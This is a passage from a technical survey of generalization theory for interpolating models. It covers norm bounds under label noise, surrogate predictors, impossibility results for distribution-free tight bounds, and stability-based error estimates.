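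They assume Gaussian inputs x and labels w*·x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Let T be the total variance of the input features. With high probability, every weight vector w that fits the training set and has length at most B, for B no smaller than the length of w*, satisfies

$$\text{squared test error} \le (1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\,T}{n}$$

where γ shrinks as n grows. If the inputs' variance is spread over many more than n directions, the least-norm interpolant has a length of at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(n/T). Using this length for B gives

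$$\frac{B^2\,T}{n} \approx \left(\sigma + \|w^*\|\sqrt{\frac{T}{n}}\right)^2$$

When T is small compared with n, this expression is close to σ², the lowest possible squared error on noisy labels. For example, let ‖w*‖ = 1, T = 1 and n = 10,000. If σ² = 0.5, the length is about 72 and the expression equals 0.51. If σ² = 1, the length is 101 and the expression equals 1.02.

In this setting, the weight norm automatically follows the noise level, which Belkin doubted a capacity term could do. This bound is correct because norms grow under label noise, the same growth that makes the kernel bounds in an earlier section fail.

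The result depends on the bound having no extra constant factor. An earlier bound of almost the same form holds for much more general data, but its large constant and logarithmic factors make it too loose. The norm must also be close to the minimum, because raising the limit on the norm by 10 per cent raises the bound by 21 per cent.

Koehler and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Bartlett and Long's theorem, which doesn't cover bounds that use the training error or the noise level. They also assume Gaussian inputs, which rules out Bartlett and Long's second source of data, where inputs repeat.

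The guarantee is less precise than the example suggests, because γ can be large for moderate n. The proof allows a constant of up to 66 in γ, and with that value, bringing γ down to 0.1 takes more than a million examples. Koehler and colleagues expect a similar bound to hold for inputs that aren't Gaussian, but they don't prove it, and they describe deep networks as a remaining challenge.

### Surrogate predictors

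*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) applies two-sided uniform convergence to a substitute for the trained model. It proves that applying the method directly to the least-norm interpolant in noisy linear regression fails. If a class contains the interpolant with probability above two thirds, the two-sided bound for that class can't stay at or below 1.5σ² as n grows, although the interpolant's true error can approach σ².

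Their substitute, or surrogate, is the least-norm interpolant for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. The gap of the original interpolant is the sum of three differences:

- the interpolant's test error minus the surrogate's test error, which tends to zero when overfitting is benign,
- the surrogate's test error minus its training error, which uniform convergence shows to be small,
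- the surrogate's training error on the noisy labels minus the interpolant's, which is the average squared noise and tends to σ².

This gives the correct total, but uniform convergence explains only the middle part. The noise level enters separately through the last part, and computing the surrogate requires the noise-free labels. The result therefore helps explain why the interpolant works, but it does not give a bound that can be calculated for a real data set. A correction to the paper added an assumption missing from the original proof, so the result now needs the same conditions as the earlier analysis of benign overfitting that it reinterprets.

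A second kind of surrogate discards some of the information in the training data. In Negrea and colleagues' example, inputs are strings of bits, and the classifier errs only on the exact opposites of its training inputs. As with the reversed data set, this tiny error rate is enough to make two-sided uniform convergence fail. The surrogate averages the classifier over random values of the first k bits of every training input. With 100-bit inputs and 1,000 training examples, their bound on the average gap is about 1.4 per cent for k = 20 but vacuous for k = 10.

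### Typical interpolators and clean error

Another way to avoid the worst case is to study the typical interpolator. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) shows, for two kinds of data, that the test error of an interpolator drawn uniformly at random concentrates around one value. A class can therefore contain some very bad interpolators that a random draw almost never produces. Like the marginal-likelihood bound, this result describes random draws, not trained networks.

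Belkin's lower limit also does not apply to bounds on clean error, which can be zero at any noise level. Madhow and Wang prove such a bound for their randomly drawn networks. They allow any labels at up to m₀ known positions in the training set and assume the other labels are correct. The corrupted examples only reduce the number of useful examples from n to n − m₀. However, the theorem also requires that a smaller network fit every label, including the wrong ones, and the bound gets worse as that network grows.

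### One bound for every distribution

Even a bound that uses the whole training set and the learned classifier can't always be tight. Gastpar, Nachum, Shafer and Weinberger prove this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* for model classes whose VC dimension is at least twice the number of training examples.

Suppose a class shatters a set of 20,000 images, and each image has a fixed random label. The training set consists of 10,000 random draws from these images. One learner returns the correct labelling of all 20,000. Another picks at random among the labellings that agree with the training set. Both classifiers fit the training data, and we can't tell from a classifier and the training data which learner produced it.

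The first classifier has no test error. The second is wrong on about half of the images it hasn't seen. Those images make up at least half of the set, so its test error is about 25 per cent or more. Any single estimate must therefore be off by at least about 12.5 points for one of the two classifiers. The theorem shows that any estimate misses by about this much, roughly half the time or more, for one of the two kinds of learner.

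Every image in this example has one correct label. A bound that must be tight for all distributions, including noisy ones, must also be tight for the noise-free distributions in this example, so allowing label noise doesn't make the requirement easier to meet. The paper suggests that the theorem applies to many margin, norm and sharpness bounds, but acknowledges that other researchers may disagree about which ones.

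Knowing the learning algorithm only partly helps. Suppose each input has three bits, and the label is the parity of some unknown subset of them, meaning 1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The training examples are 100 with label 1 and 010 with label 0. Two rules fit: "the first bit" and "the parity of the first and third bits". A learner that prefers rules without the third bit returns the first rule. Its test error is zero if the first rule is true and one half if the second is true, but the training set is the same in both cases.

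The paper proves a general trade-off of this kind. If an algorithm learns some rules well from few examples, and other rules produce similar training sets, no bound can be tight for that algorithm on all these rules. When the rules are sums modulo 11 instead of parities, any estimate of such a learner's test error is off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4. Choosing at random between the two possible errors, 0 and about 0.9, does hardly worse than this limit.

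Photographs aren't labelled by a randomly chosen parity rule, and the paper accepts that a bound may not need to be tight on every distribution. It recommends that researchers proposing new bounds specify the distributions for which they are tight, or make explicit assumptions about the algorithm. Koehler and colleagues specify the distributions, so the tightness of their bound depends on an assumption about the data that may not be possible to confirm from a training set.

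### Algorithms that do have tight bounds

A follow-up paper, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), examines when a tight bound exists for a particular algorithm and a particular collection of distributions. It first strengthens the negative results. For a class with a large VC dimension d and at most √d/10 training examples, there are some collections of rules for which no estimate of the test error is reliable. If the algorithm always returns a rule from such a collection when one fits the training data, any estimate is off by at least 0.25 with probability at least 1/6. For a VC dimension of 10^12, this result covers training sets of up to 100,000 examples.

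Gastpar and colleagues also relate the existence of a tight bound to the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss. In the parity example, if both rules are equally likely given the training set, the test error is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. Its variance is then 1/16, and any estimate is off by at least 0.25 for one of the two values. If the training set almost determines the test error, the variance is small and an accurate estimate exists.

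An algorithm provably has a tight bound if removing several training examples hardly changes its loss. If we retrain without some of the examples, the error rate on those examples estimates the new classifier's test error. When the algorithm is stable in this sense, that error rate is also a good estimate for the original classifier. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) studies a related condition, based on how much one example can change the predictor during training. It separates cases where stability explains a small gap between training and test error from cases where it provably cannot.

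A classifier can fit wrong labels and still have this kind of stability. One example is the nearest-neighbour classifier with 10,000 training examples and a flip rate of 0.2. Removing 1,000 examples can change its predictions on only about a tenth of new inputs, and the new nearest neighbour is just as likely to have a wrong label as the old one. The classifier trained on the remaining 9,000 examples disagrees with about 32 per cent of the removed labels, give or take 3 points, which is close to the full classifier's noisy test error of about 32 per cent. Uniform stability, by contrast, has its worst possible value for this classifier.

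Such an estimate can fall within Belkin's narrow range. If a stable classifier has a noisy test error of 42 per cent at η = 0.4, a test on 1,000 removed examples typically gives an upper limit of about 45 per cent. The removed examples have labels as noisy as new ones, so the error rate on them already includes the noise. But this method measures the error much as a held-out test set would, and it gives little insight into why the classifier does well.
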